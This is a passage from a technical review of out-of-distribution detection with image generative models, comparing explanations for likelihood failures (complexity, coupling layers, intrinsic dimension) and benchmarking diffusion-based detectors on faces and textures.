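where $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the mean image and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances. For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature is negative in every colour channel, so the dataset with less pixel variance gets the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance per pixel averages 0.058 to 0.067 in the three channels of CIFAR-10 and 0.048 to 0.052 in those of SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the low-contrast samples did in the Gaussian example above. As a check, they pulled pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

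They call the approximation crude, and the result for arbitrary weights covers only constant-volume flows.

### Image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared twelve datasets under Glow and PixelCNN++. Two were artificial, one made of images of a single random colour and the other of random noise. In both, each pixel value is uniformly distributed, with a variance of about 0.083, which is higher than CIFAR-10's. The single-colour images ranked highest of all, at 0.25 bits per colour value under PixelCNN++, and the noise ranked lowest, at 8.22, compared with 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images. Pixel variance is therefore not the general explanation, since it would place both artificial datasets below CIFAR-10 by the same amount. This does not contradict the formula of Nalisnick and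 colleagues, because these models are not constant-volume flows. The two artificial datasets differ in how well one pixel predicts its neighbours.

Serrà and colleagues attribute the ranking to image complexity, which they estimate by $L(\mathbf{x})$, the size of the image after lossless compression in bits per colour value. Across all the datasets, the correlation between $L$ and the log-likelihood under the CIFAR-10 models was between −0.90 and −0.96. The datasets include blank images and pure noise, which widen the range of complexity, so the correlation among ordinary photographs may be weaker.

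They also averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the log-likelihood rose at each step. Averaging also pulls the pixel values towards mid-grey, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of complexity. The single-colour images are better evidence because they are simple but have high variance.

To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

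$$S(\mathbf{x})=-\log_2 p_\theta(\mathbf{x})-L(\mathbf{x})$$

with both terms in bits per colour value. The compressor acts as a general-purpose image model that assigns each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length. $S$ is then a log-likelihood ratio, and it is high when the general model predicts the image well compared with the CIFAR-10 model. The table gives AUROCs for Glow. The two-sided test rejects log-likelihoods that are far from the ID average in either direction.

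| OOD data | Log-likelihood | Compressed size alone | Two-sided test | Corrected, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Complexity accounts well for SVHN, where compressed size alone gives almost the same AUROC as the log-likelihood. It does not account for faces, which compress slightly better than CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 0.414 on compressed size) and so should have a slightly higher likelihood, but have a slightly lower one.

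The corrected figures are also somewhat too high, because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the ID data. Under $S$, even CIFAR-10 test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against these training images, where a perfect method would give 0.5. PixelCNN++ hardly had this problem, with an AUROC of 0.514, and its corrected AUROC on CelebA was only 0.776.

Later work has confirmed that complexity affects likelihood, but not that this correction works in general. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the parts of a diffusion model's ELBO that come from low noise levels, and proposed a different likelihood ratio to correct for it. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.599 for diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and 0.583 with the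 correction of Serrà and colleagues.

### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to see why simple images rank so high. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, consist largely of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $\mathbf{x}_a$, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, $\mathbf{x}_b$:

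$$\mathbf{y}_b=(\mathbf{x}_b+t(\mathbf{x}_a))\odot\exp(s(\mathbf{x}_a))$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are outputs of a neural network, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The layer adds the sum of the $s$ values to the log-likelihood, so large values raise it directly. But they also magnify the difference between $\mathbf{x}_b$ and $-t$, which lowers the Gaussian density at the end of the flow. Large $s$ values thus give a net gain only where $-t$ closely predicts $\mathbf{x}_b$. Any image whose hidden pixels are easy to predict therefore gets a high likelihood.

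In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, generally of a similar colour. A flow fitted to FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, could predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the top or bottom half of the image in alternate layers. The first layer predicted its hidden half badly, but the next two predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. Training on clothes alone could not teach a model to infer one half of a digit from the other. Instead, the first layer had encoded the top half of the image in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it.

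Kirichenko and colleagues tested this account by narrowing the network inside each coupling layer so that it could no longer copy pixel detail. The flow trained on FashionMNIST then gave clothes a higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, but SVHN images still ranked slightly above the faces.

Flows can also learn to tell datasets apart when trained to do so. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two clearly. CelebA, which was not used in training, still had a likelihood similar to that of CIFAR-10.

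An older comparison, *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019), also points to architecture. It found the problem milder in flows built from densely connected networks than in PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the neural models. Coupling layers cannot fully explain the problem, since PixelCNN has none. PixelCNN does predict each pixel from others nearby, so local correlation may be the common cause.

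### The same kind of flow on features

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared pixel space with representation space directly. They extracted 1,792 features per image with EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the features of CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs:

| OOD data | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on EfficientNet features |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
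| SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

Detection of face images as out-of-distribution was therefore already saturated in 2020, with an older type of density model and without CLIP. Bhuyan's result does not depend on diffusion. Kirichenko and colleagues add that the features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. The results on house numbers show that broad pretraining does not guarantee saturation, even on images that look nothing like CIFAR-10.

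The two models differed in architecture as well as input space. The pixel model used convolutional networks and checkerboard masks, while the feature model used fully connected networks and split the feature vector in half. Feature vectors also have no neighbouring pixels for a flow to exploit, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of EfficientNet's learned features from the benefit of removing that shortcut.

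### Estimation error and probability mass

Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error for the misranking. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had earlier illustrated this idea with a one-dimensional Gaussian that was too simple for its data. The best fit had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its density was highest at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. Two narrow clusters at −1 and 1, for example, would produce such a fit.

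The rival explanation is the typical-set hypothesis, according to which even the true density can be high at OOD images. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) based a new outlier test on this hypothesis in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The two-sided test in the table above gives some idea of how well this approach works. It raises Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845, but its AUROC on CelebA is 0.458 because the log-likelihoods of faces are neither unusually high nor unusually low. Since faces hardly ever occur in CIFAR-10, their ordinary log-likelihoods are easier to explain by estimation error than by the typical-set hypothesis.

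A model can give high density to images that it almost never generates. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) observe that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives high density to house numbers but never generates them. They explain this with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary locally. A model can have very high density around a low-dimensional set of images and still give that set almost no probability, because the set occupies so little volume.

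A mixture of two Gaussians shows the size of the effect. Suppose ID images vary with standard deviation 1 in 20 directions and 0.01 in all the others, while OOD images vary with standard deviation 1 in only 10 directions and 0.01 in the rest. Narrowing one direction from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the peak density by 100, so narrowing ten multiplies it by $10^{20}$. If the fitted model gives the OOD component a weight of $10^{-12}$, it will generate an OOD image about once in a trillion samples, but its density will still be $10^{8}$ times higher at the centre of the OOD component than at the centre of the ID component.

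This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. Kamkari and colleagues argue that it arises only when the OOD data have lower intrinsic dimension than the ID data, which would fit the finding that models trained on SVHN do not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from an identity that holds for any model:

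$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x})]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The average number of bits needed to encode OOD images equals their entropy $H(q)$ plus a penalty for using the wrong model. If their entropy is low enough, they take fewer bits than ID images despite the penalty. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow results, SVHN images took 2.057 bits under a model fitted to SVHN and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so the penalty was roughly 0.33 bits. But CIFAR-10 images took 1.41 bits more under their own model than SVHN images did under theirs, and the penalty cancels only about a quarter of that difference.

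### Where the accounts conflict

Several of these explanations are compatible. The architecture could cause the estimation error that Zhang and colleagues describe, and that error could matter most for simple or low-dimensional images. Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the true density of the ID data is close to zero at OOD images. The typical-set hypothesis conflicts with these explanations because it implies that even a perfect density model could fail.

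Higher average likelihood on ID data cannot settle the dispute. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that any bounded density can be changed to be arbitrarily high at any finite set of other images while keeping its values on all the training images. In line with this, *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* found no correlation between a model's likelihood and its ability to detect OOD data.

Artificial images with a known density would give a clearer answer, because researchers could rank them by both the exact density and a fitted model. Any misranking that appeared only in the fitted model would be estimation error. Researchers could also separate complexity from intrinsic dimension. For example, versions of one fixed noise image at different brightness levels form a one-dimensional set, but each image compresses badly. If a CIFAR-10 model gave them low likelihood, low dimension alone would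 not be enough to cause the misranking.

Why pixel-space likelihood misranks real photographs remains an open question. *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists estimation error, low-level features and complexity as separate explanations.

### When OOD images are easier to denoise

A diffusion model provides another detection score, reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and treats a large difference from the original as a sign of OOD data. In the newest analysis, Javid and colleagues show that this method can fail even with a perfect denoiser.

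Let $\mathbf{x}_t=\alpha_t\mathbf{x}+\beta_t\boldsymbol\epsilon$ be the noisy image, with $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ standard Gaussian noise. The ideal ID denoiser $D_p$ returns the mean of all the ID images that could have produced $\mathbf{x}_t$, weighted by their probability. $D_q$ is the ideal denoiser for the OOD data. On an OOD image, the error of the ID denoiser splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x}-D_p(\mathbf{x}_t)=\big(\mathbf{x}-D_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)+\big(D_q(\mathbf{x}_t)-D_p(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)$$

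When this is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, because $D_q(\mathbf{x}_t)$ is the mean of $\mathbf{x}$ given $\mathbf{x}_t$. Subtracting the average squared error on ID images gives the reconstruction gap:

$$\Delta(t)=B(t)+\frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2$$

$$B(t)=\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_q[\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{x}_t]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}_p[\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{x}_t]$$

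Detection needs a positive $\Delta(t)$. The last term in the first equation measures the mismatch between the two score functions and is never negative. The denoisability gap, $B(t)$, is the difference in how much uncertainty remains when each dataset has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the OOD images are easier to denoise.

The result corrects an earlier claim by Shoushtari and colleagues that the ID denoiser's expected error is always larger on OOD images than on ID images. Their inequality compares two denoisers on the same OOD images, which leaves out $B(t)$. (Shoushtari is an author of both papers.)

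In the Gaussian example from the previous section, ID coordinates have variance 1 and OOD coordinates have variance 0.64. With $\alpha_t^2=\beta_t^2=\tfrac12$, the ideal ID denoiser leaves a variance of 0.500 per ID coordinate, and the ideal OOD denoiser leaves 0.390 per OOD coordinate. $B(t)$ is therefore −0.110 per coordinate. The mismatch adds only 0.020, so the ID denoiser makes a smaller error on OOD samples than on ID samples.

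Javid and colleagues estimated both terms on real images, with SVHN as OOD data and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. They approximated $D_q$ with a denoiser fitted to SVHN. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the negative denoisability gap, so SVHN images had the lower reconstruction error. The sum of the two estimates was within 8.3% of the measured gap. These two dataset pairs had the most strongly reversed rankings in the benchmark, and Javid and colleagues did not report the same measurement for faces. They also measured reconstruction error rather than likelihood, but the two are related because a diffusion model's ELBO is largely a weighted sum of denoising errors.

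### The two-sheet example

Javid and colleagues also construct a case in which the ID and OOD data have the same intrinsic dimension. The ID data lie on two parallel flat sheets, half on each, separated by a distance $\omega=2m$. The OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them and vary in the same way along it. The two datasets differ only in the coordinate perpendicular to the sheets, which is $m$ or $-m$ for ID data and 0 for OOD data.

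Dividing the noisy perpendicular coordinate by $\beta_t$ gives a number $u$. The ideal ID denoiser predicts the clean coordinate as

$$m\tanh(\zeta_t u/2),\qquad \zeta_t=\alpha_t\omega/\beta_t$$

where $\zeta_t$ is the distance between the noisy sheets in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is heavy, the denoiser cannot tell which sheet a point came from, so it predicts a value near 0. That is wrong for every ID point and almost right for every OOD point. At $\zeta_t=0.5$, the mean squared error in this coordinate is about $0.94m^2$ for ID data and $0.06m^2$ for OOD data. At $\zeta_t=10$ the sheets are easy to tell apart, and the error is almost zero for ID data and about $0.84m^2$ for OOD data. The theorem states that the ranking is always reversed below some value of $\zeta_t$ and always correct above another.

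In this example, OOD data can reconstruct better than ID data even though their supports are disjoint and the denoiser has no estimation error. An exact density would reject every OOD point, because the clean ID density is zero on the middle plane. The example therefore does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' argument about likelihood, but it shows that reconstruction error can fail to detect OOD data even without estimation error.

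Heavy noise hides the difference between ID and OOD data in the reconstruction error, but the difference still shows in the denoiser's uncertainty. The ID denoiser is least certain which sheet a noisy point came from when the point falls near the middle plane, and OOD points fall there more often. The total posterior variance is therefore higher on average for OOD data at every intermediate noise level, which motivates the second signal in the DUO detector.

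### CIFAR-10 and SVHN in both spaces

In 2025, Ding and colleagues repeated the original CIFAR-10 and SVHN comparison with diffusion models. They plotted histograms of the negative log-likelihood for one model fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels and another fitted to ResNet-18 features. On pixels, SVHN again had the higher likelihood, so the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 was not specific to older models. On features, the likelihood distinguished the two datasets much better.

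Their explanation resembles that of Kirichenko and colleagues. In pixel space, images cluster by colour, brightness and texture. Two pictures of different objects can be close together, while shifting an object by a few pixels can move an image far from its original position. An encoder that groups images by content removes much of this variation.

Ding and colleagues give no AUROC for either histogram. Other results for pixel-space diffusion on this pair are less extreme, and Javid and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.545 for diffusion likelihood, which is close to chance rather than reversed. The ResNet-18 was also trained on CIFAR-10's class labels and the pixel model was not, so the histograms do not show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

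## Benchmark results for pixel-space diffusion detectors on faces and textures

Most diffusion detectors score an image by something other than its likelihood, such as how well the model restores a damaged copy of the image or how strongly the model's output reacts to a small change in the input. Several of these scores separate faces from CIFAR-10 images much better than likelihood does, though few come close to an AUROC of 1.0. Because these scores are not log-densities of the image, a good result shows that a pixel-space model can detect faces, but not that pixel-space likelihood can.

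### Likelihood and its complexity correction

The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues works with any model that gives a likelihood. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied it to diffusion models, measuring each image's complexity by its size as a PNG file. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.180 to 0.870.

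The correction lowers the AUROC on CelebA faces, slightly in the benchmark of Javid and colleagues and more in the tests of Heng and colleagues, from 0.574 to 0.516. Heng and colleagues found a similar drop on textures, from 0.609 to 0.553.

Kamkari and colleagues extended likelihood-based detection by also rejecting images whose local intrinsic dimension is low. Bhuyan lists an AUROC of 0.648 on CelebA for this method. The remaining detectors in this section do not use the image's likelihood.

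### Reconstruction

Reconstruction detectors differ in how they damage an image before the diffusion model repairs it, and in how they compare the result with the original.

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) adds Gaussian noise to an image and reconstructs it with a diffusion model. The right amount of noise is hard to choose, because with very little the model restores almost any image, and with a great deal it produces an unrelated picture even when the input is ID. The paper's detector, DDPM-OOD, therefore makes 100 reconstructions, each from a different noise level. It compares each reconstruction with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, which measures the distance between the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network (here AlexNet) and matches human judgements of similarity well. The detector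 standardises each of the 200 distances against ID validation images and averages them.

LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), by Liu and colleagues, hides half of the image under an 8×8 checkerboard, whose squares are four pixels wide in a 32×32 image. The diffusion model fills the gaps by running its whole denoising process from pure noise. After every step, LMD replaces the visible squares with a copy of the original noised to the matching level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. LMD repeats the whole procedure ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance as its detection score.

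*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a consistency model, which is related to a diffusion model but turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single network evaluation. If the noise is moderate, the clean image keeps the background of the original but takes on in-distribution content. For example, a model fitted to churches turns a picture of a bridge into a church with much the same surroundings. Choi and colleagues call this a projection.

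The LPIPS distance between an image and its projection is a possible detection score, but a large background can swamp the change in content. Projection Regret corrects for this by projecting twice. Let $\Pi_\alpha$ and $\Pi_\beta$ be projections from two noise levels, $d$ the LPIPS distance and $\mathbf{x}'=\Pi_\alpha(\mathbf{x})$ the first projection. The detection score is

$$S(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{E}\big[d(\mathbf{x},\Pi_\beta(\mathbf{x}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d(\mathbf{x}',\Pi_\beta(\mathbf{x}'))\big]$$

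Since $\mathbf{x}'$ already has ID content, projecting it again should mainly change the background. Subtracting that change leaves the change in content. The full detector sums $S$ over several pairs of noise levels, which Choi and colleagues chose by searching for settings that detect rotated ID images.

All three detectors use LPIPS, which relies on a pretrained network, so they are not purely pixel-space methods. The network makes a large difference on some data. When Liu and colleagues replaced LPIPS with mean squared error, LMD's AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.992 to 0.155. But the detectors use LPIPS only to compare an image with its own reconstruction, not with the ID images. If the diffusion model restores a face well, the distance is small, even if the network clearly distinguishes faces from trucks.

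### The path from image to noise

DiffPath, the detector of Heng and colleagues, follows an image along the probability flow ODE in ten steps until it becomes noise. At each step, the network outputs $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta$, a rescaled version of the score function that gives the direction of the path. The change in $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta$ between steps approximates the path's curvature.

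DiffPath reduces an image to six numbers by summing the first, second and third powers of all the entries of $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta$ over the whole path, and doing the same for the changes in $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta$. It includes the odd powers because they preserve signs. The six numbers separate CIFAR-10 images from their negatives with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.500 (chance) for an earlier version that used a single number based on squares.

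Finally, DiffPath fits a mixture of Gaussians to the six summary statistics of the ID images and rejects test images with low density under it. The mixture models the density of these statistics, not of the image itself. The diffusion model does not have to be trained on the ID data, and Heng and colleagues use a single one for many ID datasets.

Two newer detectors also examine the score function. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) combines the function's size and curvature in one statistic. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka and colleagues, 2026) tests its symmetry. If an image is flipped, rotated or shifted, the score function should change in the same way, at least for images like those in the training data. GEPC treats a failure to do so as a sign that the image is OOD.

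### Posterior covariance

Shoushtari and colleagues developed EigenScore, a detector that measures the variation among the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image $\mathbf{x}_t$. They assume that this variation is greater for OOD images because a model fitted to ID data is less certain about them.

An identity due to Miyasawa makes the calculation possible. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and $D$ is the ideal denoiser, then

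$$\operatorname{Cov}[\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{x}_t]=\sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The covariance of the possible clean images is proportional to the denoiser's Jacobian. The covariance's eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions of uncertainty, and EigenScore needs only the largest few.

The Jacobian of a 32×32 colour image has about 9.4 million entries, so EigenScore does not compute it in full. It starts from a few random directions $\mathbf{v}_k$ and moves $\mathbf{x}_t$ a small distance $c$ forwards and backwards along each. The difference between the two outputs, divided by $2c$, approximates the Jacobian times $\mathbf{v}_k$. EigenScore makes the resulting vectors perpendicular and of unit length, uses them as the new directions, and repeats. After a few rounds, they settle on the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which are

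$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2c}\,\big\|D(\mathbf{x}_t+c\,\mathbf{v}_k)-D(\mathbf{x}_t-c\,\mathbf{v}_k)\big\|_2$$

In their ablations, Shoushtari and colleagues add up the three largest eigenvalues and average the total over 20 noise draws at each of five noise levels. They then standardise the five averages against in-distribution images and sum them.

EigenScore cannot work when the ID data are Gaussian, as in the earlier example, because the ideal denoiser is then linear and its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Every input gets the same eigenvalues, so the AUROC is 0.5. The method needs ID data with more structure, such as separate clusters that noise makes hard to tell apart.

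### Reconstruction and feature sensitivity together

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, combines reconstruction error with a measurement taken inside the denoiser. It moves the noisy image a distance $\delta=0.1$ forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and records how an intermediate layer $\phi$ responds:

$$\mathbf{r}_j=\frac{\phi(\mathbf{x}_t+\delta\mathbf{v}_j)-\phi(\mathbf{x}_t-\delta\mathbf{v}_j)}{2\delta}$$

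The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^{\mathsf T}$, where the rows of the matrix $R$ are these 32 responses. This resembles EigenScore's measurement, but DUO takes its measurement before the output layer because later layers can hide a response that is visible earlier.

DUO needs a layer, a set of noise levels and a weight for each measurement. It chooses all of these from 500 ID images. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the ID images from rotated and upside-down copies of themselves. It then keeps the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its mean, across the ID images. After standardising reconstruction error and sensitivity to $z_R$ and $z_J$, it computes

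$$S=\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J$$

The rotated and upside-down copies also determine $\gamma$, which is 0.206 for CIFAR-10 and 0.507 for CelebA.

### Running costs

Javid and colleagues timed six detectors on one A100 graphics card, processing one image at a time.

| Detector | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
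| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |

At these speeds, LMD would take about 22 days to process the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and DUO about 47 minutes. LMD is slow because each of its ten repairs takes 1,000 denoising steps, which must run one after another. DUO needs 192 evaluations for sensitivity (32 directions, two ways, at three noise levels) and five for reconstruction, but it can run them in parallel, so it takes no longer than DiffPath, whose ten steps are sequential.

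DDPM-OOD originally needed many more evaluations because it reconstructs each image from 100 starting points. This takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps even with a fast sampler, and would take 50,500 without one. Projection Regret, which is not in the table, takes one evaluation per projection. Heng and colleagues count 1,000 evaluations per image for plain likelihood.

All of these detectors except DiffPath also need a diffusion or consistency model trained on the ID data. Javid and colleagues call this a limitation of DUO when ID data are scarce or training is expensive.

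### Faces

The table gives the AUROC on CelebA in the benchmark of Javid and colleagues.

| Detector | What it measures | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Log-density of the image | 0.599 | 0.484 |
| Corrected likelihood | Log-density adjusted for compressed size | 0.583 | 0.466 |
| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction after adding noise | 0.642 | 0.496 |
| LMD | Reconstruction of hidden squares | 0.834 | 0.595 |
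| SCOPED | Size and curvature of the score function | 0.850 | 0.821 |
| DUO | Reconstruction and feature sensitivity | 0.872 | 0.544 |
| EigenScore | Posterior covariance | 0.873 | 0.427 |
| DiffPath | Path from image to noise | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| GEPC | Symmetry of the score function | 0.935 | 0.563 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, most of the alternatives are far better than likelihood, but none is near-perfect. The test used 500 images from each dataset, which gives a standard error of about 0.01 for an AUROC near 0.87, so DUO, EigenScore and DiffPath are too close to rank. GEPC is the best detector here and also the fastest of those timed, so a longer running time does not ensure better accuracy.

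Javid and colleagues ran DiffPath with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, so the model had already learned from the kind of image it was supposed to detect. In Heng and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, DiffPath's AUROC on CelebA was 0.897 with a diffusion model trained on CelebA, but 0.502 with one trained on ImageNet and 0.484 with one trained on CIFAR-10. A designer who had only CIFAR-10 images could not have built the version that works. Training on CelebA may also explain why DiffPath does as well with CIFAR-100 as with CIFAR-10, while most other detectors do much worse with CIFAR-100.

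DUO's result depends on how its two measurements are weighted. On CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, reconstruction error alone gives an AUROC of 0.827 and sensitivity alone gives 0.800. Equal weights give 0.918, but the weights selected using rotated and upside-down images give only 0.872. In a diagnostic test, Javid and colleagues used a separate set of CelebA images to select the detector's layer and noise levels, and the AUROC rose to 0.941, still short of saturation.

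EigenScore's 0.427 with CIFAR-100 is below chance, which means that the leading eigenvalues tend to be smaller for faces than for ID images, the opposite of what the method assumes. (Shoushtari and colleagues gave 0.700 for this pair in October 2025.)

MSMA, a pixel-space detector, measures the size of the score function at several noise levels and flags images whose values are unusual for ID data. It uses a separate model for each ID dataset and needs only ten evaluations. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Heng and colleagues reran MSMA from open-source code and obtained AUROCs of 1.00 on CelebA faces, 0.986 on textures, and only 0.615 on CIFAR-100.

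If that result holds, pixel-space diffusion models contain enough information to detect faces almost perfectly, and failures to do so come from the choice of detection score. Heng and colleagues describe MSMA as a special case of DiffPath that leaves out curvature. One difference is that MSMA measures the score function at separate noise levels while DiffPath sums across them, but Heng and colleagues did not test whether this explains the gap. The result needs replication, because Javid and colleagues left MSMA out of their benchmark and reruns of other baselines have given widely different results on this pair of datasets.

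### Textures

Fewer papers report results on textures. Javid and colleagues tested four detectors on them, and the figure for Projection Regret comes from Choi and colleagues.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.756 | 0.627 |
| DiffPath | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| GEPC | 0.831 | 0.721 |
| Projection Regret | 0.910 | – |
| DUO | 0.947 | 0.832 |

Heng and colleagues found a higher AUROC for DiffPath, 0.923 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. This result depends less on having a suitable diffusion model than the result on faces does, since models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet still gave AUROCs between 0.841 and 0.872. In the same experiments, LMD had an AUROC of 0.667 and DDPM-OOD 0.598, about the same as plain likelihood.

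DUO leads on textures but not on faces, and GEPC does better on faces than on textures. Older generative models that use likelihood do worse than chance on textures. Choi and colleagues list 0.27 for Glow and 0.33 for PixelCNN++. They also list 0.94 for the energy-based model CLEL, slightly better than Projection Regret.

Textures are harder to detect when the ID dataset is much broader. With 64×64 ImageNet images as ID data, DUO's AUROC on textures falls to 0.813. A later version of DiffPath has the highest AUROC, 0.860, while LMD is near chance at 0.486.

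### Swapping the ID and OOD datasets

The same detectors do much better when faces are the ID data. These figures also come from Javid and colleagues.

| Detector | ID CelebA, OOD CIFAR-10 | ID CelebA, OOD SVHN | ID SVHN, OOD CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.507 | 0.753 | 0.636 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.922 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| LMD | 0.886 | 0.950 | 0.872 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| GEPC | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.865 |
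| DiffPath | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.328 |
| EigenScore | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.994 |
| DUO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

DUO reaches 1.000 against CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. For the pair CIFAR-10 and CelebA, every detector in the table except likelihood performs better with CelebA as the ID dataset than with CIFAR-10. DDPM-OOD improves the most, from 0.642 to 0.922. Graham and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2022, with an AUROC of 0.685 for detecting CelebA images with a CIFAR-10 model and 0.990 for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CelebA model. Heng and colleagues found that likelihood improved too, from 0.574 to 0.814.

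DUO's AUROC also saturates at higher resolution. With faces from FFHQ at 256×256 pixels as ID data, it is 0.999 both on AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, and on microscope images. Detectors in pixel space, like those in representation space, can therefore reach saturation when the ID data are suitable.

Part of the asymmetry in reconstruction error follows from the decomposition that Javid and colleagues derived. Swapping the ID and OOD datasets reverses the sign of the denoisability gap, but the mismatch between the score functions is never negative. At a given noise level, an ideal denoiser's average error therefore cannot be lower on the OOD data in both directions. The measurements are consistent with this. With reconstruction error alone, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 0.148 when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and 0.993 when SVHN is. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the corresponding figures are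 0.827 and 0.996.

### Why the breadth of the ID data might matter

CelebA contains only faces, aligned so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. CIFAR-10 contains ten kinds of object from many angles and against many backgrounds. This difference in breadth is an obvious possible cause of the asymmetry, but none of these benchmarks varies breadth alone, so the explanation below is conjecture supported by indirect evidence.

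One possible explanation is that a diffusion model trained to restore varied images has to learn rules that apply to almost any picture, such as how edges continue and how shading changes, and it can use those rules to restore faces too. A model trained only on aligned faces can rely on the layout of a face, which doesn't help it restore images of other objects, such as trucks.

Results from Graham and colleagues fit this account. They turned ID images upside down, which disrupts the layout but leaves local detail almost unchanged, and treated them as OOD. DDPM-OOD detected upside-down faces with an AUROC of 0.933, but upside-down CIFAR-10 images with only 0.632. SVHN is an exception. Its images are all house numbers, but the AUROC was only 0.582, possibly because some digits look much the same upside down.

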